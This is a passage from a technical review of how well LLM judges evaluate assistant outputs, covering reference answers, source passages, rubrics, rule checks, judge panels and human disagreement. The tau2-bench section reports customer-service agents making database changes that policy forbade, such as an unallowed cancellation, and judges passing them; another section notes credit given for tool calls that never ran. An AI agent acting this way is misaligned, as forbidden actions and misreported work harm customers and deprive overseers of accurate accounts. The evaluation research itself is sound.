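| **Reference answer** | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| **Both** | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the factual questions, the reference helped the judge even more than the source did. Part of that advantage is automatic, because a correct short answer largely repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

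For the news summaries, giving the judge only a reference summary didn't help, and adding one to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, but the judge tended to flag a correct sentence as an error if the reference didn't mention it. It wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had the reference.

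The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Shi and colleagues asked which of two responses was better, and a good example can help with that even if it is not the only good answer. Kumar and colleagues asked whether each sentence was true, which a reference summary can't settle when it leaves out the relevant facts. Their summary result comes from one judge and one dataset, but repeated runs gave nearly the same figures.

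The same distinction applies to an assistant that answers students' questions. A reference answer works well for checking whether a response gives the right exam date. But if a student asks how to start a proof, the judge's instructions need to allow hints that aren't in the reference.

### Source passages

Among substitutes for a reference answer, source passages have the most direct evidence supporting their use, at least for checking whether a response is faithful to its sources. Kumar and colleagues had three judges assess 1,100 claims from 11 datasets, with and without the document each claim was supposed to be based on. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

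One of their examples shows why. Someone asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had found did not give a cost. One of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply sounds careful, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge could also read the passages, it flagged the reply.

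In a test on questions answered from retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% when it had the full text, but raised slightly more false alarms. When they hid the right source among as many as ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors it found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

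Giving the judge a wrong source did more harm than giving it none. When the judge received the passages for a different question, it raised about 21 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. A help desk could have this problem if its search step returned the policy for coursework extensions instead of the one for exam deferrals.

Kumar and colleagues work at the company Hosho. Fewer than half of the predictions they recorded in advance met their targets. The figures for the 1,100 claims are among their more reliable results, because they use existing human labels and the gain appeared in all 11 datasets. In a separate test on summaries of long documents, the gain was very small, from 0.689 to 0.700.

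Faithfulness is also narrower than correctness, as the JAMN Bot results showed. The retrieved passages are therefore a reasonable substitute for a reference answer when a team wants to detect unsupported claims. They are weaker evidence that an answer is right and complete, unless the team has checked that the search reliably finds the governing rule.

### Rubrics and marked examples

A rubric can tell a judge what counts as an error, but it usually contains no facts to check the answer against. Kumar and colleagues separated the effects of criteria and facts in an experiment on 166 answers. Giving the LLM judge the source accounted for the entire increase in errors found. A list of what the answer had to do reduced false alarms the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer, but did not help the judge find more errors. They separated these effects after their planned analysis had failed, so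 the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

Some rubrics contain the answer. The criteria in the BLUEX v2 exam study came from official answers, so they worked much like a reference answer split into parts. The criterion "gives the correct deadline" leaves the judge to find the deadline, whereas "says two working days" supplies it. The second kind of criterion is a short reference answer, so the developer will need to update it when the rule changes.

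The physics study shows that a rubric with marked examples can be misleading for broad judgements of quality. The same five models marked short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics, giving each a score out of 100.

| Marker | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| **Judges, blind** | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| **Judges with marking guidance** | 53.6 | 9.8 |
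| **Judges with guidance and marked examples** | 64.0 | 4.3 |

The guidance barely changed the marks. Adding essays with their human marks as examples reduced the average error to between 3 and 6 marks, depending on the model, but the judges' ranking of the essays still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The judges had learned which marks people usually give but not which essays people thought were better. The human markers hardly agreed with each other on the ranking, so the study can't show whether the judges were poor at ranking or had no stable ranking to match.

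Results were much better for plots. Three of the models scored 1,400 scientific plots from 0 to 5, with only a general description of the scale as their rubric. Their ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.83 with the human ranking. The models also saw the notebook leading up to each plot, which explained what the plot was meant to show. So a general rubric can work when the judge can see most of what matters, such as axes, labels and the shape of a curve.

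The comparable qualities in an assistant's response are whether it addresses the question, keeps to a required format, or gives away the solution to an exercise. The tutoring studies suggest that judges can assess some of these without a reference answer, though most of this evidence comes from small samples. There is little reason to expect a rubric to help a judge detect a plausible but false claim.

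### Rule checks

Some errors leave a record that a simple program can read. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied such errors with tau2-bench, a test in which a model works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. The agent talks with a simulated customer and can change records in a database. For every task, the benchmark stores the correct final state of the database, called the gold state, which serves as a reference.

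Im ran 2,160 conversations and compared the results of the gold-state check with the verdicts of an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The judge read each conversation and the agent's actions but did not see the gold state or the company's policy. The counts below are calculated from the figures in the paper.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold state: pass** | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
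| **Gold state: fail** | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| **Total** | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The two agreed on 56.2% of the conversations, and kappa was only about 0.07. The judge marked fewer than 8% of the conversations that ended in the wrong state as failures. When it judged the conversations twice, it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of them.

The gold state is also an imperfect standard. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand, judging whether the agent had handled the task correctly. When the results were weighted to represent the full set, the gold-state check agreed with their labels in 82% of cases and the judge agreed in 58%.

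In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent changed a record it should have left alone. For example, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow him to cancel. The agent cancelled it, and the conversation ended politely. In the main experiment, the judge passed all 11 conversations, even when it had the policy. Some of the transcripts had been shortened to fit the prompt, so Im repeated the test with the full text and with stronger judges.

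| Check | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 10 | 1 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini with policy** | 11 | 0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 9 | 4 |
| **GPT-4.1 with policy** | 10 | 3 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6 | 11 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol with policy** | 0 | 40 |
| **Simple rule** | 0 | 2 |
| **Gold state** | 0 | 9 |

Under the simple rule, a conversation fails if the task called for a change to the database and none took place, or if a change took place that the task did not call for. The rule does not use a language model.

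The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because Im used the same information to define them. A change counted as forbidden if it was not among the benchmark's expected changes and people had labelled it wrong, so the rule could not miss one. The rule also needs one fact from the benchmark's answers for each task, which amounts to a very small reference. Its few false alarms are better evidence, as is its 77% agreement with people on whether the agent had handled the task correctly.

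The rule can't detect whether a change was the right one. In 53 conversations, people found a wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule flagged 24 of them. In most of the other 29, the task required a change, but the agent made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

The policy document was a poor substitute for a reference answer in this study. It made almost no difference to the two weaker judges and led the strongest one to mark most of the good conversations as failures. On whether the agent had followed the policy, no method in the main comparison beat a rule that always answers "yes". People also found this question hard, with a kappa of only 0.31 between the two annotators.

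*OmniStepBench* (2026) describes a related problem in other tests of agents, where judges sometimes gave credit for work that an agent had only described, such as a tool call that appeared in the text but never ran. The benchmark used fixed rules to pick out suspicious scores, and a second model then reviewed them and rejected 143 as unsupported. A program that checks the log for the tool call would be a more direct test.

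Good evidence therefore supports using rule checks for a narrow set of questions, such as whether an action happened or a formula gives a forbidden value. An assistant that only answers questions offers fewer opportunities for such checks. For example, a program could compare the dates in its responses with a table of current deadlines, but someone would have to maintain the table.

### A stronger judge, or several judges

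A stronger model can solve more problems and recall more facts, so it needs a reference answer less often. The blind physics marks are consistent with this, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught more forbidden changes than the smaller models.

But a better model can't make up for missing information. The three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested on the 1,100 claims differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17. The highest balanced accuracy among them was 0.587 without the source, and the lowest was 0.775 with it. For a question about local rules, supplying the right page of the policy will probably improve accuracy more than paying for a better judge.

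A judge may also overrate its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that models were more likely to pass a wrong response if they had written it themselves. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and smaller with a human reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) found no significant bias of this kind when judges had reference answers, and that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers to it correctly. A team that uses one model as both assistant and judge without reference answers should therefore be cautious about high scores.

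Using several judges solves this only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by the model Jev Noul on medical questions. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the study's datasets, the median verdict of the three LLM judges was never more accurate than the best single judge and was up to 12.8 percentage points less accurate. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results.

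Yeadon and colleagues also found little benefit from averaging their five judges' marks on the university exams. The averaged mark was off by 21.6%, compared with 20.2% for the best judge. Badshah and Sajjad had more success with a panel of three judges, whose agreement with people reached a kappa of 0.79, but those judges had reference answers.

The problem is hardest to avoid when the assistant runs on one of the strongest models, since there may be no clearly better judge. A team can use a small set of human labels to correct the bias in a judge's scores. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A team that would otherwise need 400 labelled answers would still need at least 200.

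## Studies in which the human reviewers disagree

When a validation sample has only one human label per answer, readers can't tell whether another person would have chosen the same label. Several studies have collected ratings from two or more people on the same items and kept the ratings separate, so readers can compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

### Human–human agreement as a comparison

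A kappa of 0.5 between a judge and a reviewer is disappointing if two reviewers reach 0.9 on the same answers, and quite good if they reach 0.5. But human–human agreement is not the highest kappa a judge can get. Suppose half the answers are good, each rater is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and the raters make their mistakes independently. The kappa between two raters is then

κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

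where a and b are the shares of answers they label correctly. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time have a kappa of 0.36. A judge that is always right has a kappa of 0.60 with either of them. So under these assumptions, human–human kappa marks the point where the judge is as accurate as one reviewer, and the actual limit is its square root.

The assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently is often false. When reviewers share a mistake, a judge that gives the right answer can agree with them less than they agree with each other.

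The comparison also has to use the same kind of human label on both sides, because a majority or average is easier to agree with than one person, as the BiWi results showed. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, pairs of experts had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 on whether a formula was valid. The judge's kappa was 0.82, at the bottom of that range, even though the researchers compared it with the majority of five experts.

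Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared LLM judges with single reviewers and with the mean of three reviewers. On one criterion, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.474. The judges' average correlation was 0.418 with single people and 0.519 with the mean of three, so they looked worse than a person in the first comparison and better in the second. A fairer method is to leave one person out and score both that person and the judge against the remaining people, which the alternative annotator test does as a formal procedure.

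### Mistakes, vague criteria and different standards

Two reviewers may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the criterion is vague, or because they hold answers to different standards. The remedies differ. Rechecking the policy will show whether a reviewer misread a deadline, and extra reviewers will outvote most such mistakes, but they won't help much if nobody knows what the criterion means.

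*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how models respond when a user disputes what they have said. Two experts labelled the same 100 responses with the same codebook. Their kappa was 0.91 on whether the model explicitly apologised, but only 0.54 on the outcome of the disputed claim, which is a vaguer criterion. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the lower figure, since the experts agreed so closely about apologies. The LLM judge's kappa with the first expert on the outcome label was 0.52, so the judge and the experts probably struggled with the same fine distinctions.

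Differences in reviewers' standards are easiest to spot when their disagreements mostly go one way. In Afrasyab (2026), *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, a program deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, and four models replied to what was left. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. Two independent clinicians and four LLM judges labelled the same 50 replies.

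| Rater | Share of replies passed |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 84% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 80% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 72% |
| **More lenient clinician** | 70% |
| **Grok 4.3** | 66% |
| **Stricter clinician** | 52% |

The clinicians agreed on 37 replies and disagreed on 13, with a kappa of 0.47. Their pass rates imply that the more lenient clinician passed 11 of the disputed replies and the stricter one passed the other 2. Disagreements caused by random slips would have split more evenly, so the two clinicians probably had different thresholds for how much caution a reply needs.

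All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Whether the judges are too lenient therefore depends largely on which clinician's standard is appropriate, and a study with only one clinician would not have shown this.

The study is small, and some of its prompts were flawed. The 50 replies came from 33 distinct prompts. By Afrasyab's own audit, 24 of these broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered safely. The gap between judges and clinicians was wider on the clinical prompts that really lacked information, so the flawed prompts don't seem to have caused it.

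### When more than one label is defensible

Sometimes a single reviewer would accept either label, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most validation studies still make reviewers pick one label, and Guerdan and colleagues argue that this can lead a team to choose the wrong judge.

Suppose a help desk's rubric says that a response must name the office that takes the form. Of 100 responses, 40 name the office, 30 mention no office, and 30 only link to the office's web page. Pass and fail are both defensible for the responses with a link, but reviewers pass them when they have to choose. Judge A would also accept either label for these responses, but fails them when it has to choose. Judge B passes them, as the reviewers do, but also passes 10 of the 30 responses that mention no office.

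| | Matches with reviewers, one label each | Kappa | Clearly bad responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | 70 of 100 | 0.44 | 0 of 30 |
| **Judge B** | 90 of 100 | 0.74 | 10 of 30 |

Judge B has the higher kappa, although judge A makes no clear mistakes. If the reviewers and the judges could mark every label they found acceptable, judge A would match the reviewers on all 100 responses.

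Guerdan and colleagues call the set of labels that a rater finds acceptable a response set. They show that forced choices, in which raters must choose one label, lose information about these sets. In one of their examples, 20% of raters accept only "yes", 50% accept only "no", and 30% accept both and choose between them at random, so 35% say "yes". The result would be the same if 35% of raters accepted only "yes" and the rest accepted only "no". But in the first case half of the raters accept "yes", which matters to a moderator who wants to remove anything that many people could reasonably call toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be worked out from forced choices only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit.

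They then tested how often this leads to a poor choice of judge, using 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times with a forced choice and ten times with response sets. For each measure of agreement, they picked the judge with the best score and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was.

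Guerdan and colleagues report that judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. The final version of their paper covers nine commercial models. An earlier version with eight models gives the example of toxicity, where Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets but second worst by forced choice, which ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. On some other tasks, kappa picked the right judge.

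The main weakness is that the human response sets were simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of rates based on the models' behaviour. The models' rates ran from 0.1 to 0.53 when judging whether summaries were fluent, so the plausible range for people is wide. The experiments show that using forced choices can lead to selecting a poor judge, but how often this happens in practice depends on the rate for people, which the study did not measure.

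The simplest remedy is for the help desk to add a rule that a link counts as naming the office, or a third label for responses where both verdicts are reasonable. If a team has already collected forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest having people rate a small subset using both forced choices and response sets. In their simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with response sets for every item.

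### Experts and crowdworkers

An LLM judge's agreement with people also depends on which people a study asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The judges were six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The table gives correlations for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

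| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coherence** | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| **Consistency** | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| **Fluency** | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| **Relevance** | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This judge looks moderately good when compared with the experts' ratings but useless when compared with the crowd's. These are correlations rather than kappas, but quadratic-weighted kappa can't exceed a positive Pearson correlation, so switching to it wouldn't improve the crowd result.

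The last column shows that the crowdworkers didn't click at random, since each one's ratings were fairly close to those of the other four. A better judge wouldn't have agreed more with the crowd. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

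The article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's ratings, while the system that wrote the summary explained almost none. In the experts' ratings, the system explained 18% to 34% of the variance. A developer would therefore learn almost nothing from the crowd's ratings about which system writes better summaries, however consistent those ratings are.

Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once. Some of the experts' agreement therefore comes from this procedure. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges, and it doesn't show that the experts were right.

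LLM judges do not always side with experts. In an older comparison, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between two responses to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4, prompted to act as an expert, agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time on the same questions.

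The written explanations suggest that GPT-4 and the experts used different standards. GPT-4 tended to treat detailed responses as clear. The experts preferred short, simple responses, and some psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm or harm a client. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but a current LLM judge could also interpret a criterion like "clear" differently from experts.

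### The same reviewers on different criteria

The studies above differ in their judges, reviewers and items, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the criterion. Mukherjee and colleagues kept all three constant while varying the criterion. Five LLM judges and three human reviewers scored the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

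| Criterion | Two people | A judge and a person | Two judges | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task quality** | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 88% |
| **Linguistic acceptability** | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 58% |
| **Hallucinations** | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 66% |

On task quality (whether the answer did what the question required), the judges agreed with the human reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. On linguistic acceptability (whether the language is natural and correct) and hallucinations (invented content), the judges agreed with each other about as well as the reviewers did, but they agreed much less with the reviewers.

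Noisy human ratings can't explain the low percentages. If the judges tracked people's shared view as closely as a typical person does, noise would lower both correlations equally and the percentages would stay near 100%. The judges must have been responding to something else as well, or missing something people noticed.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to task quality being verifiable and the other two criteria being subjective. This is plausible, but it rests on only one verifiable criterion. Hallucinations also don't fit the explanation well, since reviewers can in principle check whether an answer contains an invented fact. The low correlation between reviewers may mean that they didn't check, or couldn't. The results also varied by language, with a gap between judge–judge and judge–human correlation of 0.227 in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu.

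A team with its own assistant would do better to calculate agreement separately for each criterion. An average over these three would have understated the judges' agreement with human reviewers on task quality and overstated it on the other two.

### Models that agree with each other more than with people

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of online maths tutoring to test whether high agreement between several LLM judges is evidence that their labels are right, especially when people disagree. For each wrong or incomplete answer, a rater chose from five diagnoses, including a slip in carrying out the right method and a conceptual gap (a mistaken mathematical idea). A sixth label was for cases with too little information to decide.

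Two researchers labelled 100 transcript segments independently and disagreed on 29. They settled these in about 90 minutes by going back to the transcript and the codebook, without seeing any model's label. Three models from different companies then labelled the same segments, using the same codebook and 17 worked examples.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| **Two people, before discussion** | 0.588 |
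| **Each model and the agreed human labels** | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| **Two models** | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| **Majority of the three models and the agreed human labels** | 0.568 |

The models did well by the usual comparison, since their kappas with the agreed human labels were close to the kappa between the two people. That comparison slightly overstates their performance, because the agreed labels should be more accurate than either person's first attempt.

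If the agreed human labels were correct and the models made unrelated mistakes, the kappa between two models would be roughly the product of their kappas with those labels, or about 0.3. It was actually about 0.77, so the models disagreed with the human labels on many of the same segments and in the same way.

Most often, the models diagnosed a conceptual gap where people had not. They also withheld a diagnosis for lack of evidence less often: each model did so in 9% or 10% of segments, compared with 21% for the people. In one segment, a student's response was cut off partway through a division, before the final answer. The people withheld a diagnosis, while all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. A tutor who trusted that label might reteach an idea the student already understood.

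More capable models might not solve this. A newer Gemini model with the maximum reasoning effort had a kappa of 0.594, almost the same as the best of the three. But the sample was chosen to include many hard cases, and two of the diagnoses had only six examples each, so the overall kappas don't predict performance on ordinary tutoring sessions.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that LLM judges agreed more with each other than with people when comparing pairs of answers to health questions in three Indian languages. Kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. The dataset has no figure for agreement between human reviewers, so inconsistent human labels may explain part of the low agreement between judges and people.

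### What a panel of judges adds

A team may take a majority vote of several judges in the hope of cancelling out individual errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

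To measure how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, and n_eff is the number of independent votes that would carry about as much information as the k judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, n_eff is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same φ could not raise n_eff above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Ten human labels were worth roughly 4 to 6 independent votes.

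| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| **MNLI** | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| **SNLI** | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| **AlphaNLI** | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| **RewardBench** | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between the judges' errors, which averaged 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation, apparently because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

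Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed about. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

A panel can still be useful to a team that doesn't know which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the majority vote beat that average by more than four percentage points. This explains why a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues could recommend panels, since, according to Kohli, it compared them with the average judge rather than the best one. Finding the best judge requires human labels, and a team with enough labels to do that may not need the panel.

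Panels also help with mistakes that only one judge makes. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 marked 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three judges marked 30% of them on average. GPT-5.5's judgments alone would have ranked it second-safest of the four models, but the full panel ranked it third.

The results for Mukherjee and colleagues' three criteria show both effects. The next table gives approximate correlations with the average of two people's scores, calculated from the figures in the paper.

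| Criterion | One judge | Average of five judges | One other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task quality** | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| **Linguistic acceptability** | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| **Hallucinations** | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Averaging the judges' scores removed some noise on every criterion. On task quality, the averaged scores agreed with human reviewers better than a single person's did. On the other two criteria, the average of five judges still agreed with them less well than a single person did, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never close the gap.

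Split votes are probably a panel's most useful output. On MNLI, the majority was right on 91% of the items where all nine judges agreed and 63% of the rest, so a team could send split votes to a person first. Unanimous votes still shouldn't be treated as settled, because the judges were wrong on 9% of the items they agreed on, while independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

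The stricter clinician in the medical study rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges had passed. The panel agreed more with that clinician when a pass required all four votes (kappa 0.56) than when two were enough (0.30), but Grok alone reached 0.55. Requiring unanimity makes a panel stricter, which helps if the judges are too lenient but doesn't correct an error they all share. Because the study covered only 50 replies, Afrasyab treats the ranking of these rules as exploratory.

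### Consistent judges and correct judges

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that disagreement between people is a reason to use a judge. Reviewers get tired and apply vague rules differently from one day to the next, while a judge can apply the same threshold to thousands of answers. A judge might disagree with reviewers because it is more accurate than they are. This is consistent with the formula for independent errors, in which an accurate judge has only a modest kappa with inaccurate reviewers.

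The tutoring study shows why consistency alone can't establish who is right. The models were more consistent with each other than the two people were, but this would be equally true if the models were right and the people wrong. The evidence against the models is in the disputed segments, where anyone can check that the transcript breaks off before the student's final answer.

A team can make that kind of check systematic by having a person review the disputed items without knowing the source of each label. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for two judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer who did not see the benchmark labels examined every item in a 990-item subset on which at least one judge disagreed with the benchmark's label, plus a control sample on which both judges matched it. On JudgeBench, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disagreements and with JEV on one. This is much better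 evidence that GPT-6 is the more accurate judge than its higher agreement with the benchmark labels, which might have been wrong.

The control sample is needed because reviewing only the disagreements would never uncover mistakes that the judges and the benchmark share.

The reviewer's independence matters too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two researchers relabelled benchmark items for hallucinations separately, then discussed them while able to see the original labels and two models' predictions. If they still disagreed, they settled the label by a vote that counted the original label, their own two labels and the two models' predictions. On a yes/no question, two models that agreed would therefore determine the label whenever the researchers were split. This procedure may well have corrected some bad labels, but the new labels are weak evidence that the models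 were right, because the models' own answers helped determine them.

Even careful blind review can't settle a disagreement between reviewers who hold different standards. If one clinician wants a reply to ask for the missing details and another is satisfied with a general warning, rereading the reply won't show who is right. The organisation that runs the assistant has to decide which standard it wants, write it into the rubric, and then compare the judge with reviewers who apply it.

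## Weak agreement on single answers and useful averages over many

A judge can misjudge many single answers and still give a useful average, because some of its mistakes cancel out. The string-matching rule in the trivia study, for instance, ranked the models almost exactly as people did. Whether this works depends on the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it fails), and above all on whether both stay the same across systems.

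### From error rates to a pass rate

Let p be the true share of good answers, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge passes most of the good answers and also some of the bad ones, so its overall pass rate is

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 marks the answers of two assistants.

| | Truly good | Good and passed | Bad but passed | Judge's pass rate | Kappa |
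|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A** | 80% | 72% | 8% | 80% | 0.50 |
| **Assistant B** | 60% | 54% | 16% | 70% | 0.52 |

The judge puts the assistants in the right order but halves the gap between them. Subtracting one observed pass rate from the other gives the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.5 here. This multiplier, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

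A judge with any J above zero will rank the two assistants correctly if it has the same error rates for both and marks enough answers. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this for pass/fail scores in *LLMs Judging LLMs*. Even a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5 would eventually rank A above B, although its kappa is below 0.1 for both assistants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need, for each assistant, about 80 human labels, 290 verdicts from the first judge or 9,600 from the second.

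Assistant A's score is exactly right only because the judge's two kinds of error happen to cancel out. Of every 100 answers, the judge passes 8 bad ones and fails 8 good ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy at which the errors cancel as (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). For this judge it is 80%, so assistants with a true accuracy below 80% score too high and those above it score too low. A perfect assistant would score 90%, and one that was always wrong would score 40%.

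### Errors that averaging does not remove

Now suppose that assistant B's bad answers are more convincing than A's, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.2 for B alone. B's pass rate becomes 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86, which makes it appear six points better than A when it is 20 points worse. Collecting more verdicts would only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking. Averaging removes random error, such as the luck of which answers are in the sample, but not a difference in the judge's error rates between the two assistants. If the team had validated the judge only on A's answers, it would have measured a kappa of 0.50 and missed the problem.

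*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that a judge can rank a worse model above a better one because the judge is less accurate than both, even if it has no bias towards fluent writing or its own model's answers. Suppose a judge without reference answers gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right and marks a response correct when it matches its own answer. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, and it marks each model's wrong answers correct because they match its own. The first model therefore scores 95 with 85 correct answers, and the second scores 85 with 95 correct answers.

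The same paper proves that even a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can overstate or understate a pass rate by up to 10 points. With no other information, a team could be sure which of two systems is better only if their judged pass rates differed by more than 20 points.

When scores have three or more levels, the judge can also reverse the order of two systems even if it treats all systems alike. Suppose a judge scores answers 0, 1 or 2, and its only error is to give a 2 to every answer that deserves a 1. An assistant whose answers all deserve a 1 will average 2.0 instead of 1.0. It will rank above a better assistant that correctly averages 1.2 because 60% of its answers deserve a 2 and the rest a 0. Vossler and colleagues prove that the true order can be impossible to recover from such scores alone, however many answers the judge marks. In their experiments, rankings held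 up under a range of assumptions about the judge on some datasets but not on others, such as the maths benchmark Omni-MATH.

### Correcting the pass rate

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true pass rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the first example, it turns 80% and 70% back into 80% and 60%. In the second, B's 86% becomes (0.86 + 0.2 − 1) / 0.1 = 60%, also correct. But dividing by 0.1 turns a one-point error in the pass rate into a ten-point error in the estimate.

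The correction can make a score less accurate if the team measures the error rates on one assistant and applies them to another. With A's specificity of 0.6, B's corrected score would be 92%, further from the truth than the raw 86%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two larger models judged their answers. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, so a negative number means Qwen appeared better.

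| | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| **True lead** | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| **Raw judge scores** | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| **Corrected with shared error rates** | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| **Corrected with separate error rates** | −0.2 | −6.6 |

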